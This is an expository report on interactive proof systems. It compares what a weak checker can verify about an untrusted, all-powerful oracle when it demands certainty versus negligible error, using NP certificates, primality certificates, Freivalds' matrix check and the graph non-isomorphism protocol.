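# Certainty and high confidence in checking the answers of an untrusted oracle

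## The oracle, the checker and two standards of acceptance

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. One part of it, the theory of interactive proofs, concerns a weak party that questions a much more powerful one and has no reason to trust the replies. The weak party cannot work out the answers alone and can only test the replies. It must decide in advance whether to accept only claims it is certain of or to tolerate a tiny, known chance of error. Around 1990, theorists showed that by tolerating such a chance and asking random questions, the weak party can check what seems to be a far larger range of claims.

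Scott Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* illustrates the situation with a story he learned from the complexity theorist Steven Rudich. A man on a street corner tells a crowd that he is God. When they ask for proof, he offers to beat anyone at chess, and he beats Kasparov. The crowd grants that he plays well. He then claims that beating him when he plays White is mathematically impossible, and that anyone can confirm this by trying every possible sequence of moves as Black. A nerd in the crowd objects that there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. The crowd could lose to him every day for a century and still not know whether some untried line of play would defeat him.

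The nerd is right about the games, but his conclusion is wrong. The crowd can ask a short series of random questions, each following up on the previous answer, and either become as confident as it likes that White has a winning strategy or catch the man in a lie. Aaronson credits this result to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir in 1990. Their method, the sum-check protocol, replaces chess with a game about polynomials.

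Nobody in the crowd can check the claim to be God, because nothing determines what would make it true. The chess claim, that White has a strategy from the opening position that wins against every possible reply, is either true or false regardless of who makes it. Questioning can confirm the chess claim, but not that the speaker is God. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that ordinary chess might have a clever strategy for White that takes no godlike computation once someone has thought of it, so a mortal who had found it might also pass.

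The setting consists of a precisely stated claim, a strong party that may lie about it (the oracle), and a weak party that follows its own procedure honestly (the checker). The technical literature calls these parties the "prover" and the "verifier". The oracle may have unlimited computing power, while the checker can do only a modest amount of work. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, remarks that distrust underlies every proof system, since a checker who trusted the oracle would need no proof. The oracle cannot foresee the checker's questions. In a lecture that retells the chess story with a super-intelligent alien, Aaronson (2008), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, describes an oracle that can compute anything but has to commit to each answer before it hears the next question.

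### Certainty and high confidence

A checker that requires certainty never accepts a false claim. One that requires only high confidence may accept a false claim, but with at most some stated probability, such as one in a million, whatever the oracle does. Goldreich associates the first standard with mathematical proof, which aims at certainty, and the second with cross-examination in court, which aims to establish a fact beyond reasonable doubt. He adds that an explicit bound on the probability of error is arguably an extremely strong form of the courtroom standard.

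That probability is taken only over the coin tosses the checker uses to choose its questions, with the oracle assumed to be as cunning and hostile as possible. It is not an estimate of how likely the oracle is to lie.

The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives the example of Marla, who claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in the left cup and which in the right. Marla then tastes both and names them. If she cannot taste the difference, she has no information about how the coin fell, so she has exactly a 50% chance of being right, whatever strategy she uses. Arthur does not need to judge whether Marla is honest or what she stands to gain, but he does need a fair coin. If he alternated left and right instead, she could learn the pattern and pass every time without tasting anything.

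*Completeness* means that an honest oracle can get the checker to accept a true claim. Goldreich requires this to work every time, while the textbook chapter requires only a probability of at least 2/3. Checkers can handle the same claims under either definition, because *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) shows how to rebuild any interactive proof so that an honest oracle never fails.

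*Soundness error* is the highest probability, over the checker's own random choices, with which any lying oracle can bring the checker to accept a false claim. In symbols, a protocol has soundness error at most ε if, for every false claim x and every strategy the oracle might follow,

Pr[the checker accepts x] ≤ ε.

"Every strategy" includes those in which the oracle's answers depend on everything it has heard so far, and those that require computations no computer could carry out. *Perfect soundness* means ε = 0, which complete certainty requires.

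Furer and colleagues point out that probabilistic guarantees like this bound assume ideal, unbiased coin tosses and may fail when the checker uses a pseudorandom generator instead, whereas perfect soundness holds however poor the coins are. Some protocols, including Marla's test, also require the checker to hide its tosses. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls this a physical assumption: an oracle that could see the tosses would pass such a test with a false claim, so the proof persuades only someone who believes the oracle cannot see them. High confidence therefore requires an assumption about what the oracle can see, though none about its honesty or motives.

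The probability that an accepted claim is false differs from ε because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before it was checked.

### Driving the error down

An error of 1/2 looks useless, and a single round with Marla would convince nobody. Repetition repairs this quickly. Suppose the checker runs the same protocol k times with fresh coins and accepts only if every run ends in acceptance. The oracle may remember the earlier runs and adapt to them. This does not help it, because the bound of 1/2 covers every strategy, including those that draw on memory, and the old tosses carry no information about the new ones. Having survived some number of runs, a lying oracle still has at most an even chance of surviving the next. Multiplying these chances gives

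soundness error after k runs ≤ (1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ.

Ten runs reduce the chance of error to 1 in 1,024. The fifty runs that Arthur and Marla agree on reduce it to about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A hundred runs reduce it to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while requiring only a hundred times as much work from the checker as a single run. An oracle that had tried to cheat the hundred-run version a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of having succeeded even once.

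The rule "accept only if every run accepts" suits protocols in which an honest oracle never fails. An honest oracle that succeeds only two times in three would pass ten runs in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. In that case the checker accepts if most of the runs accept, and according to the textbook chapter, both kinds of error still shrink exponentially with the number of runs.

Theorists call an error *negligible* if it eventually falls below one over any polynomial in n, such as 1/n² or 1/n¹⁰, as the problem size n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It is larger than 1/n¹⁰ when n is 50, but smaller from n = 59 onwards. A checker can reach an error of 2⁻ⁿ by repeating, n times, a protocol with error 1/2. In practice, people also use the word more loosely for a fixed figure such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

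Repeating the check never brings the error to zero, and it doesn't help a checker learn that a claim is false. An oracle can always make the checker reject by answering badly or not at all, so a rejection shows only that the oracle failed to prove the claim. To establish that a claim is false, the checker has to get the oracle to prove its negation, which can be a much harder kind of statement to prove.

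### Kinds of claim

Comparing the two standards requires sorting claims by difficulty. Complexity theorists do this by asking how the work grows with n, the length of the claim written out in full. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, as it does when putting a list of names in alphabetical order. For n = 100, a procedure with n² steps takes 10,000 of them and one with 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰, which is why polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "feasible". The class P contains the claims that a computer can decide in polynomial time. The checker must also run in polynomial time, but it may toss coins.

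NP contains the claims whose truth can be proved by a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time procedure can check. No false claim has a certificate. For example, a host may claim that she can seat her wedding guests at the available tables without putting two enemies at the same table. Finding a seating plan may be very hard, but anyone can check one against a list of who the enemies are. If P were equal to NP, the checker could find the certificates itself and would not need an oracle for these claims.

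The opposite claim, that no seating plan works, belongs to coNP, the class of claims whose *falsity* has a short certificate. A single workable plan refutes it. Checking every plan would prove it but takes too long, and complexity theorists widely believe that some coNP claims have no short certificates of truth.

PSPACE contains the claims that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is the claim that the player to move can force a win from a given position in Hex. A program can decide this by playing through every possible line of play, erasing each one from memory before starting the next. On an n by n board every move fills a cell, so no game lasts more than n² moves, and the program has to remember little more than the line it is exploring. It may still take a very long time, because the number of lines is astronomical. Complexity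 theory measures how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem, so theorists study chess on n by n boards rather than on a board of fixed size. As Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, this generalized chess is known to lie in PSPACE only if the rules put a polynomial limit on the number of moves. The chessmaster's claim should be read as assuming such a limit.

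Finally, NEXP contains claims whose certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose a builder claims that a square floor a trillion tiles along each side can be covered with certain patterned tiles so that all neighbouring edges match. The claim fits on a page, because a trillion takes only thirteen digits to write. The certificate is a plan of the floor showing all 10²⁴ tiles, which is too long for the checker to read.

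With EXP for the claims that a computer can decide in exponential time, the known relations are

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP,

where ⊆ means that the class on the left lies inside the class on the right and might equal it. coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. These inclusions are easy to see. A machine with little memory can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same space, which puts both NP and coNP inside PSPACE. A machine with B bits of memory has only 2ᴮ different states, so it must halt within that many steps or go round in a loop, which puts PSPACE inside EXP.

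There are far fewer proofs that the classes differ. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that P is smaller than EXP, and theorists have also proved that NP is smaller than NEXP. The 1965 result implies that at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP is a real increase, but nobody has proved this for any particular step. Nearly everyone in the field believes that all three are real increases. It is also widely believed, but not proved, that NP differs from coNP.

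### The other meaning of "oracle"

Complexity theorists also use the word "oracle" in a nearly opposite sense, for a source of answers that is correct by definition and that a computation can consult in a single step without seeing how it works. This report calls such a source a black box. A theorist might ask what a polynomial-time program could do with a black box that instantly identified which seating problems have solutions. Reasoning about black boxes can suggest what is true of ordinary computation, but Aaronson warns in the 2011 essay that it sometimes misleads. His example is that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, but this is no longer true when computations can consult a certain black box.

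Some writers on artificial intelligence use "oracle" in a way closer to the untrusted sense. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* takes an oracle to be an AI system that only answers questions, and assumes that its answers cannot be trusted. It distinguishes an "NP-Oracle", which must supply certificates, from an "IP-Oracle", which must withstand a randomised interrogation.

### The main result

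An efficient checker that requires perfect soundness can check exactly the claims in NP. If it instead asks random questions and tolerates a negligible soundness error, it can check exactly the claims in PSPACE with one oracle, and exactly those in NEXP with two or more oracles that cannot communicate with each other.

These are theorems, but with a single oracle, tolerating some error lets the checker verify more only if PSPACE is larger than NP, which is believed but not proved. With several oracles, it certainly lets the checker verify more, because NEXP is known to be larger than NP.

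## What can be checked with complete certainty

A checker that must never accept a false claim needs evidence that only true claims can have. In the early 1970s two theorists working independently, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union, made this idea precise. Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, studied problems of the form "given x, find some y" in which y is not much longer than x and an algorithm can quickly test whether y fits. Levin submitted the two-page paper in June 1972, and it appeared in 1973. The usual modern definition is in Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of that problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. A set of claims belongs to NP if there are a fixed power k and a polynomial-time test R such that, for every claim w,

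w is true ⇔ there is some y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, that passes the test R(w, y).

Here |w| is the length of w, and y is the certificate. The arrow gives completeness from left to right, meaning that every true claim has a certificate an honest oracle can provide, and perfect soundness from right to left, meaning that nothing passes the test for a false claim.

The standard example is *satisfiability*. A propositional formula joins variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". A solution is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. Take

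F = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

An oracle that claims F has a solution can offer x true, y false, z true. The checker substitutes these values, finds that every bracket is true, and accepts. The time this takes grows in proportion to the formula's length, even for a formula with a million variables.

Satisfiability matters so much because every other NP claim, including the host's claim about her wedding tables, can be rewritten as a claim that some formula has a solution. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) shows how to write a formula that describes a computer's run step by step. Some variables stand for statements like "at step t, memory square s holds symbol i", and others record the machine's position and internal state. The clauses require the run to start from the given claim, follow the machine's rules at every step and end in acceptance.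 If the machine tests certificates, a solution to the formula is a complete record of a successful test, so the formula has a solution exactly when the claim has a certificate. A run of T steps can reach at most T squares of memory, so the formula is only polynomially longer than the claim.

### When the answer is no

Suppose the oracle claims a formula has *no* solution. With three variables, the checker can try all eight combinations of values. With a hundred variables, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try, and the oracle can't prove its claim by showing any single one.

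Some formulas without solutions are easy to recognise, such as one that requires both x and not x, but nobody has found a system that gives short certificates for all of them. A formula has no solution exactly when its negation is a *tautology*, meaning that it is true under every choice of values. As Cook explains, the conjecture that NP differs from coNP is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. The conjecture covers every possible system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, including those not yet invented.

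This difference between yes and no disappears if the answers come from a trusted black box. Cook used such a black box in 1971 to compare the difficulty of problems. He counted one problem as no harder than another if a black box for the second would let a computer solve the first in polynomial time. By that measure, recognising formulas with solutions is as hard as recognising formulas without them, because a program can reverse a trusted answer. A checker cannot do this with an untrusted oracle, because it can demand a certificate for "yes" but nothing comparable for "no".

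In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If the oracle claims that there is a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres, it can list the cities in order, and the checker can add up the distances. If it claims that the shortest round trip is 940 kilometres, a route of that length proves that such a trip exists, but the checker also needs to know that no other trip is shorter. For twenty cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips to rule out, and no known short certificate does this for every map.

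The checker could try to find the shortest length by asking whether there is a trip under 1,000 kilometres, then under 900, then under 950, and so on. It can insist on seeing a route whenever the oracle answers "yes", so the salesman will never set out on a longer trip than promised. But it has to take each "no" on trust, so the oracle could make him waste fuel by falsely answering "no".

### Certificates for primes

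A claim that seems to have no certificate may have one that nobody has found yet. The best-known example is the claim that a number p is prime, which appears to be a "no" claim because it means that no whole number between 1 and p divides p.

It has always been easy to certify that a number is not prime by giving its factors. In *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, Pratt (1975) recounts a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society at which Frank Cole proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors, but presenting them took only a few minutes. Without speaking, he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the board, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number.

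For a prime there are no factors to display. When Pratt wrote, nobody knew an efficient and reliable test for primes either. His certificate for p consists of a number x and the prime factors of p − 1. The checker works with remainders after division by p, and confirms two things:

- xᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1;
- for each prime factor q of p − 1, x raised to the power (p − 1)/q leaves a remainder other than 1.

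No composite number can pass both tests. By the first test, the remainders of the powers of x on division by p return to 1 after p − 1 steps, so they repeat in a cycle whose length divides p − 1. If the cycle were shorter than p − 1, its length would also divide (p − 1)/q for some prime factor q of p − 1, and the second test would fail. The cycle therefore contains p − 1 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. If p had a divisor d between 1 and p, then d would be in the cycle, and repeatedly multiplying it by x would lead back to 1. This is impossible, because every multiple of d leaves a remainder divisible by d.

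Take p = 23 and x = 5. The prime factors of 22 are 2 and 11. When divided by 23, 5²² leaves remainder 1, 5¹¹ leaves 22 and 5² leaves 2, so both tests succeed. The checker must also know that 11 is prime, so the certificate includes a smaller certificate for 11. With x = 2, the powers 2¹⁰, 2⁵ and 2² leave remainders 1, 10 and 4 when divided by 11. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, so 5 needs a certificate too. Again x = 2 works, since 2⁴ leaves remainder 1 and 2² leaves 4 when divided by 5. The only prime factor of 4 is 2, so no further certificate is needed.

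The chain could branch at every stage, but the factors shrink quickly, and Pratt proved that the certificate has at most 4 log₂ p lines. For a hundred-digit prime that is under 1,330 lines, whereas trying every divisor up to the square root would take around 10⁵⁰ divisions. The oracle does the hard part, factoring p − 1 and then the numbers further down the chain.

The checker's certainty depends on the theorem as well as the arithmetic, because a mistake in the argument about cycles could lead the checker to accept a composite number as prime. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) removes much of that risk with a computer-checked proof that every prime has such a certificate, that no other number does, and that the certificates are short.

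Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later found a polynomial-time test for primes, published in 2004. The claim "p is prime", which had no known short certificate about thirty years earlier, could now be checked efficiently without an oracle. It would be rash to expect the same for formulas without solutions, because Pratt used a special property of primes, while a short certificate for every unsolvable formula would, by Cook's construction, provide one for every claim in coNP. Pratt found it plausible that NP and coNP differ.

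### Extracting a solution from yes and no

So far the oracle has supplied certificates. Suppose instead that it answers every question only "yes" or "no". For satisfiability, these answers are enough to give the checker a solution to test, because it can choose questions that fix the variables one at a time, as Cook describes.

Take the formula F again. The checker first asks whether F has a solution, and an honest oracle answers "yes". The checker then sets x to true. The first bracket is now satisfied, the second reduces to z, and what remains is

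z and (not y or not z).

The checker asks whether this smaller formula has a solution. The answer is "yes", so x stays true. Next it sets y to true, which leaves "z and not z", and asks again. The answer is "no", so it sets y to false, which leaves just z. It sets z to true and asks a last time, and the answer is "yes". It then substitutes x true, y false and z true into the original F. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions.

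The checker accepts only if the final substitution works, and it never relies on the answers themselves. To see what this does to a lie, add two brackets to F:

G = F and (not x or y) and (x or z).

G has no solution. If x is true, the brackets require both y and z to be true, which the third bracket of F, "not y or not z", rules out. If x is false, the first bracket requires y to be true and the last requires z to be true, which the third bracket again rules out. Suppose the oracle claims that G has a solution. Its answers to the next three questions give the checker a value for each variable. Because G has no solution, those values make at least one bracket false whatever the oracle answers, so the checker always detects the false claim. For example, an oracle that answers "yes" every time leads the checker to set all three variables to true, which makes "not y or not z" false.

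This method cannot detect a false "no". If the oracle falsely says that F has no solution, it can also answer "no" when the checker asks whether F has a solution with x true and whether it has one with x false. These answers are consistent with each other and with the first one, so the checker detects the lie only if it happens to try one of the solutions itself. With three variables, it can try all eight combinations of values. But if a formula has a hundred variables and a single solution, a checker that tries a billion combinations at random has less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding it.

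Some problems have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. Cook's example, based on factoring, is to decide whether a number b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. If it does, the checker can find the smallest such divisor with about log₂ b questions, by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie, and confirm it by division. The oracle can also prove a "no". If asked whether 1,147 has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 31, it can answer that 1,147 = 31 × 37 and add Pratt's certificates that 31 and 37 are prime. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, the checker then knows that 1,147 has no divisor in that range. For this problem an untrusted oracle is as useful as a trusted black box, even though Cook considers the problem unlikely to be in P.

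### Questions without randomness

The crowd in the chess story can also cross-examine the man, returning to earlier answers and choosing each question based on the last answer. But if a checker uses no randomness, even a long interrogation won't let it be certain of claims that have no certificate. Arora and Barak (2007) give a short proof in *Computational Complexity*.

One direction is immediate, because if a claim has a certificate, the checker can ask for it in an interrogation with one question.

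For the other direction, take any interrogation in which the checker follows a fixed procedure, runs in polynomial time and never accepts a false claim. Call the claim x, the questions q₁, q₂, …, qₖ and the answers a₁, a₂, …, aₖ. Since the checker tosses no coins, the first question depends only on x, the second only on x and a₁, the third only on x, a₁ and a₂, and so on. An oracle with enough computing power can run the checker's procedure for itself and work out every question before the conversation begins. It can then write down the whole conversation,

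q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, qₖ, aₖ,

and hand it over as one document.

That document is a certificate. To test it, the checker runs its own procedure on x, using the written answers in order, and confirms that it would have asked exactly the written questions and accepted at the end. This takes polynomial time, because a polynomial-time checker can ask only polynomially many questions and read answers of only polynomial length. If x is true, an honest oracle can get x accepted, so a certificate exists. If x is false, no certificate can exist, because an oracle that had one could give the same answers in a live interrogation. Since the checker's procedure is deterministic, it would ask the same questions and accept a false claim, which by assumption it never does.

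Every claim that a checker can verify by asking questions, without using randomness, therefore has a short certificate, and the class of such claims is exactly NP. In the example of F, the oracle's answers after the first "yes" were "yes", "no", "yes". Together they give the solution true, false, true, which is a certificate the oracle could have sent all at once.

Keeping the checking procedure secret from the oracle does not give certainty, because perfect soundness must hold against every possible series of answers, including one that fits the secret questions by luck. If the checker uses no randomness, a particular lying strategy on a given false claim either always succeeds or always fails, so a soundness error below 1 must be 0.

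The chessmaster's claim shows the same weakness. Suppose the crowd writes a program to play Black, and the program always makes the same reply to the same position. The chessmaster can work out a winning game in advance. That game proves that White can beat this program, but a better Black might still hold a draw. The crowd could add more programs, but a short interrogation can cover only a few possible lines of play, and the chessmaster knows in advance which ones.

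Cross-examining a witness works partly because the witness cannot foresee the questions. The checker can make its questions unpredictable only by choosing some of them at random. Even then, if it must never accept a wrong answer (perfect soundness), it can check only answers to problems in NP.

### Limits of the result

The theorem concerns a checker with limited time. With unlimited time, the checker could decide any PSPACE claim without an oracle, though it still could not settle some other claims, such as that a certain program will run for ever. A checker with limited time also needs no oracle for small cases. For example, a formula with thirty variables has about a billion combinations of values. An ordinary computer can try them all, and if none works, the formula certainly has no solution.

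Polynomial time is also an imperfect measure of what people can do in practice. Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even for n = 10. A certificate that took that long to test would count as efficiently checkable in theory, but no one could finish checking it.

No one has proved that NP and PSPACE differ, so it is also possible that every PSPACE claim has a short certificate that no one has yet discovered, as was once the case for primes. The chessmaster could then prove his claim to the crowd with certainty by giving them a document of manageable length. Theorists are far from ruling this out. Cook notes that no one has even ruled out an algorithm for satisfiability whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

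According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture on 23 November 2026. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns which polynomials a computer can evaluate efficiently. Both companies supplied versions that a computer can check, and Anthropic's had passed three independent checking programs, but Root.cz found no public record of a full independent review by mathematicians. The result does not by itself imply that P differs from NP, and experts disagreed about how near a proof of that is. Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt it might not be far off. Ten days after the announcement, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, told readers "don't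 hold your breath" if they expected AI to settle the question soon.

A proof that NP differs from coNP would also prove that NP differs from PSPACE, but a proof that P differs from NP would not. A program that decides a claim in polynomial memory can reverse its final answer and still use only polynomial memory, so swapping "yes" and "no" in a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem. If NP were equal to PSPACE, the same would be true of NP, so NP would equal coNP and every formula without a solution would have a short certificate that it has none.

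## Random questions and the first claims beyond known certificates, 1977 to 1989

A checker that tosses no coins can verify only claims in NP, however long it questions the oracle. Tossing coins can make checking faster and can also let the checker verify new claims. Rūsiņš Freivalds gave an early example of faster checking in 1977, when he showed how to check a claimed product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them.

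The standard way to multiply two n by n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications of numbers. Suppose the oracle claims that the product is C. The checker chooses a column v of n entries, setting each to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It computes A(Bv) and Cv and accepts if they are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, and the checker computes Bv first, so it never needs the product AB. If C is correct, the two results agree for every v.

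Take A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon marks the end of a row. Their product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the oracle claims that it is C = [19 22; 43 51], with one wrong entry. The checker is equally likely to pick any of four columns:

| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
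| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Two of the four columns expose the error, so the oracle has an even chance of escaping detection. Its chance is never higher, whatever the size of the matrices and however it chooses the errors. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Once the tosses for every other entry of v are fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dv by d, so at least one of the two choices makes Dv nonzero and exposes the error. Therefore at least half of all possible columns v expose it.

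Twenty fresh columns reduce the soundness error to less than one in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows, checking them requires about 60 million multiplications, against a billion to compute the product by the standard method. In *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (Dumas, 2018), a server takes 0.65 seconds to multiply two matrices with 2,048 rows each, and a client takes 0.01 seconds to check the result. Dumas also describes how to extend the check to any algorithm built from matrix multiplications. The oracle sends every intermediate product, and the checker reruns the algorithm, testing each product instead of computing it.

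*A probabilistic algorithm for verifying matrix products using O(n^2) time* (1993) gives a version of the check that draws v from a list of fewer than 4n columns, which takes only about log₂ n coin tosses. A checker that tried every column on the list would be certain of the answer, but it would save no time over multiplying the matrices itself.

Freivalds' check saves time but does not make any new claims checkable. Whether C is the product of A and B is a question in P, so a checker can answer it in polynomial time without randomness or an oracle. The randomised primality tests of the same decade also saved time on claims that already had certificates.

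### Two definitions from 1985

At a conference in 1985, two papers independently proposed letting a checker toss coins and question the oracle. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, contrast proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class. A book has to contain answers to every possible question, while a lecturer only has to answer the questions the students ask.

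Goldwasser and colleagues call their version an *interactive proof*. For every fixed power k, once the length n of the claim is large enough, the checker must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ and a false one with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whatever the oracle does. Both error probabilities are therefore negligible. They stress that the checker has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

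Their first example concerns square numbers and remainders. The numbers from 1 to 14 that share no factor with 15 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. When divided by 15, the squares of four of these numbers leave a remainder of 1, and the squares of the other four leave a remainder of 4. So 4 counts as a square for this purpose and 2 does not.

Suppose the oracle claims that 2 is not a square. The checker secretly picks one of the eight numbers, r, and tosses a coin. It sends the oracle the remainder of r² if the coin lands heads and the remainder of 2r² if it lands tails. The remainder is 1 or 4 after heads and 2 or 8 after tails, so an oracle that can recognise squares can always tell the checker how the coin fell.

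If the oracle falsely claims that 4 is not a square, then on tails the checker sends the remainder of 4r², which is 1 or 4 with equal chances. On heads it sends the same two numbers with the same chances, so the oracle can only guess how the coin landed. The chance that it guesses right on all n questions is 1 in 2ⁿ.

Anyone can list the squares for a number as small as 15. For a large number m, nobody knows an efficient way to recognise them without the prime factors of m. The oracle could send those factors, so these claims already had certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues studied the interrogation because it could reveal less than the factors do, and their main subject was how much knowledge a proof conveys.

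László Babai's paper at the same conference started from claims with no known certificate. Babai and Moran (1988), in a fuller account of the work, give examples about groups of matrices. One is the claim that a given matrix cannot be produced by multiplying matrices from a given list, in any order and with any number of repeats. A product that equals the matrix would refute the claim, but it is much less clear what could prove it.

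Babai called his checker Arthur and his oracle Merlin, after the king and his magician. During the conversation, Arthur only tosses coins and shows Merlin the results. Arthur then decides whether to accept by running a fixed polynomial-time test on the claim and the whole conversation. Merlin's best chance of making Arthur accept is above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* explains the names by noting that Merlin cannot predict Arthur's future tosses, but Arthur cannot hide past ones from Merlin's magic.

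In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, the checker may keep its coin tosses secret and send the oracle something computed from them. The test about squares depends on this secrecy, and they believed the secrecy allowed a checker to verify more claims than Babai's Arthur could.

### Telling two graphs apart

Babai and Moran thought the most convincing example of a randomised interactive proof was the one in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which first appeared in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other.

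An oracle can certify that two graphs are isomorphic by giving a renumbering of the points that turns one graph into the other. If it claims that they are not isomorphic, the checker can look for an obvious difference, such as in the number of lines meeting at each point, but non-isomorphic graphs can agree on many such features. The checker could also try every renumbering, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for graphs with only twenty points. Nobody has found short certificates that work for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

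To prove that G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, the oracle has to pass the following test:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. It renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the oracle.
3. The oracle replies "1" or "2", naming the graph that H came from.
4. The checker accepts if the reply matches its coin.

Let G₁ be a hexagon, six points joined in a ring, and let G₂ be two separate triangles on six points. Both graphs have six lines, with two meeting at every point. Suppose the coin toss selects G₂ and the random renumbering produces a graph H with lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The oracle sees two triangles and replies "2". It always answers correctly because no renumbering can turn a hexagon into two triangles. For large graphs, the oracle may need enormous computing power to find which of the two matches H, but the checker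 only has to renumber a graph and compare the reply with the coin toss.

Suppose that the oracle is lying and that G₂ is another hexagon, with its points numbered differently. The 720 ways to renumber six points produce only 60 different hexagons, each from exactly 12 renumberings, whether the checker starts from G₁ or G₂. So any hexagon the oracle receives is equally likely to have come from either graph.

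The same holds for any pair of isomorphic graphs. Let σ be a renumbering that turns G₁ into G₂. Every renumbering π that turns G₂ into H then has a partner that turns G₁ into H, which consists of applying σ first and π second. This pairing leaves out no renumbering on either side, so both graphs produce H in the same number of ways and

Pr[the coin chose G₁, given H] = Pr[the coin chose G₂, given H] = 1/2.

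Lecture notes by Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, state that when the graphs are isomorphic, the checker's random choice is independent of H, the graph it sends. H therefore gives the oracle no information about that choice, so unlimited computing power does not help it.

After fifty rounds with fresh coins and fresh renumberings, a lying oracle has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of having matched every toss, the same chance Marla would have if she could not taste the difference. An honest oracle always passes. The checker can also send all fifty renumbered graphs in one message and receive all fifty replies in a second. The error is the same, because if G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic, all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of tosses remain equally likely after the oracle has seen the graphs.

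The checker knows the right answer to every question it asks. It learns something only because the oracle can answer reliably if the graphs are not isomorphic, and not otherwise. Aaronson's blog post *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize* uses the same test to show how someone can become convinced that two graphs are not isomorphic without receiving a proof they could give to anyone else. A record of fifty correct replies would not persuade a third person, since the checker could have written it alone by tossing coins, renumbering graphs and filling in the answers.

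### Showing the coins

The graph test needs a hidden coin, because an oracle that can see the coin passes by repeating what it sees. But Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved, in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, that hiding coins does not affect which claims a checker can verify. They showed how to replace any interactive proof that uses hidden coins with one that uses only public coins and at most two more messages. Goldwasser and colleagues had previously concluded that hiding the coins does matter.

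For graphs, their idea is to turn the claim into one about the size of a set. If G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic, renumbering their vertices produces the same collection of graphs from each, and if they are not, the two collections do not overlap. The total number of different graphs is not always twice as large in the second case, because a more symmetric graph produces fewer of them. The hexagon produces 60 graphs and the pair of triangles only 10, for a total of 70, which is not much more than the 60 there would be if both graphs were hexagons.

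To correct for this, the protocol counts pairs of a graph H and a renumbering that leaves H unchanged. A hexagon has 12 such renumberings and two triangles have 72, so both kinds of graph contribute 720 pairs (60 × 12 and 10 × 72). In general, a graph with n points contributes n! pairs, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The set of pairs therefore has 2 × n! members if G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic and n! if they are. The oracle can certify that a pair belongs to the set by showing how to renumber G₁ or G₂ to get H.

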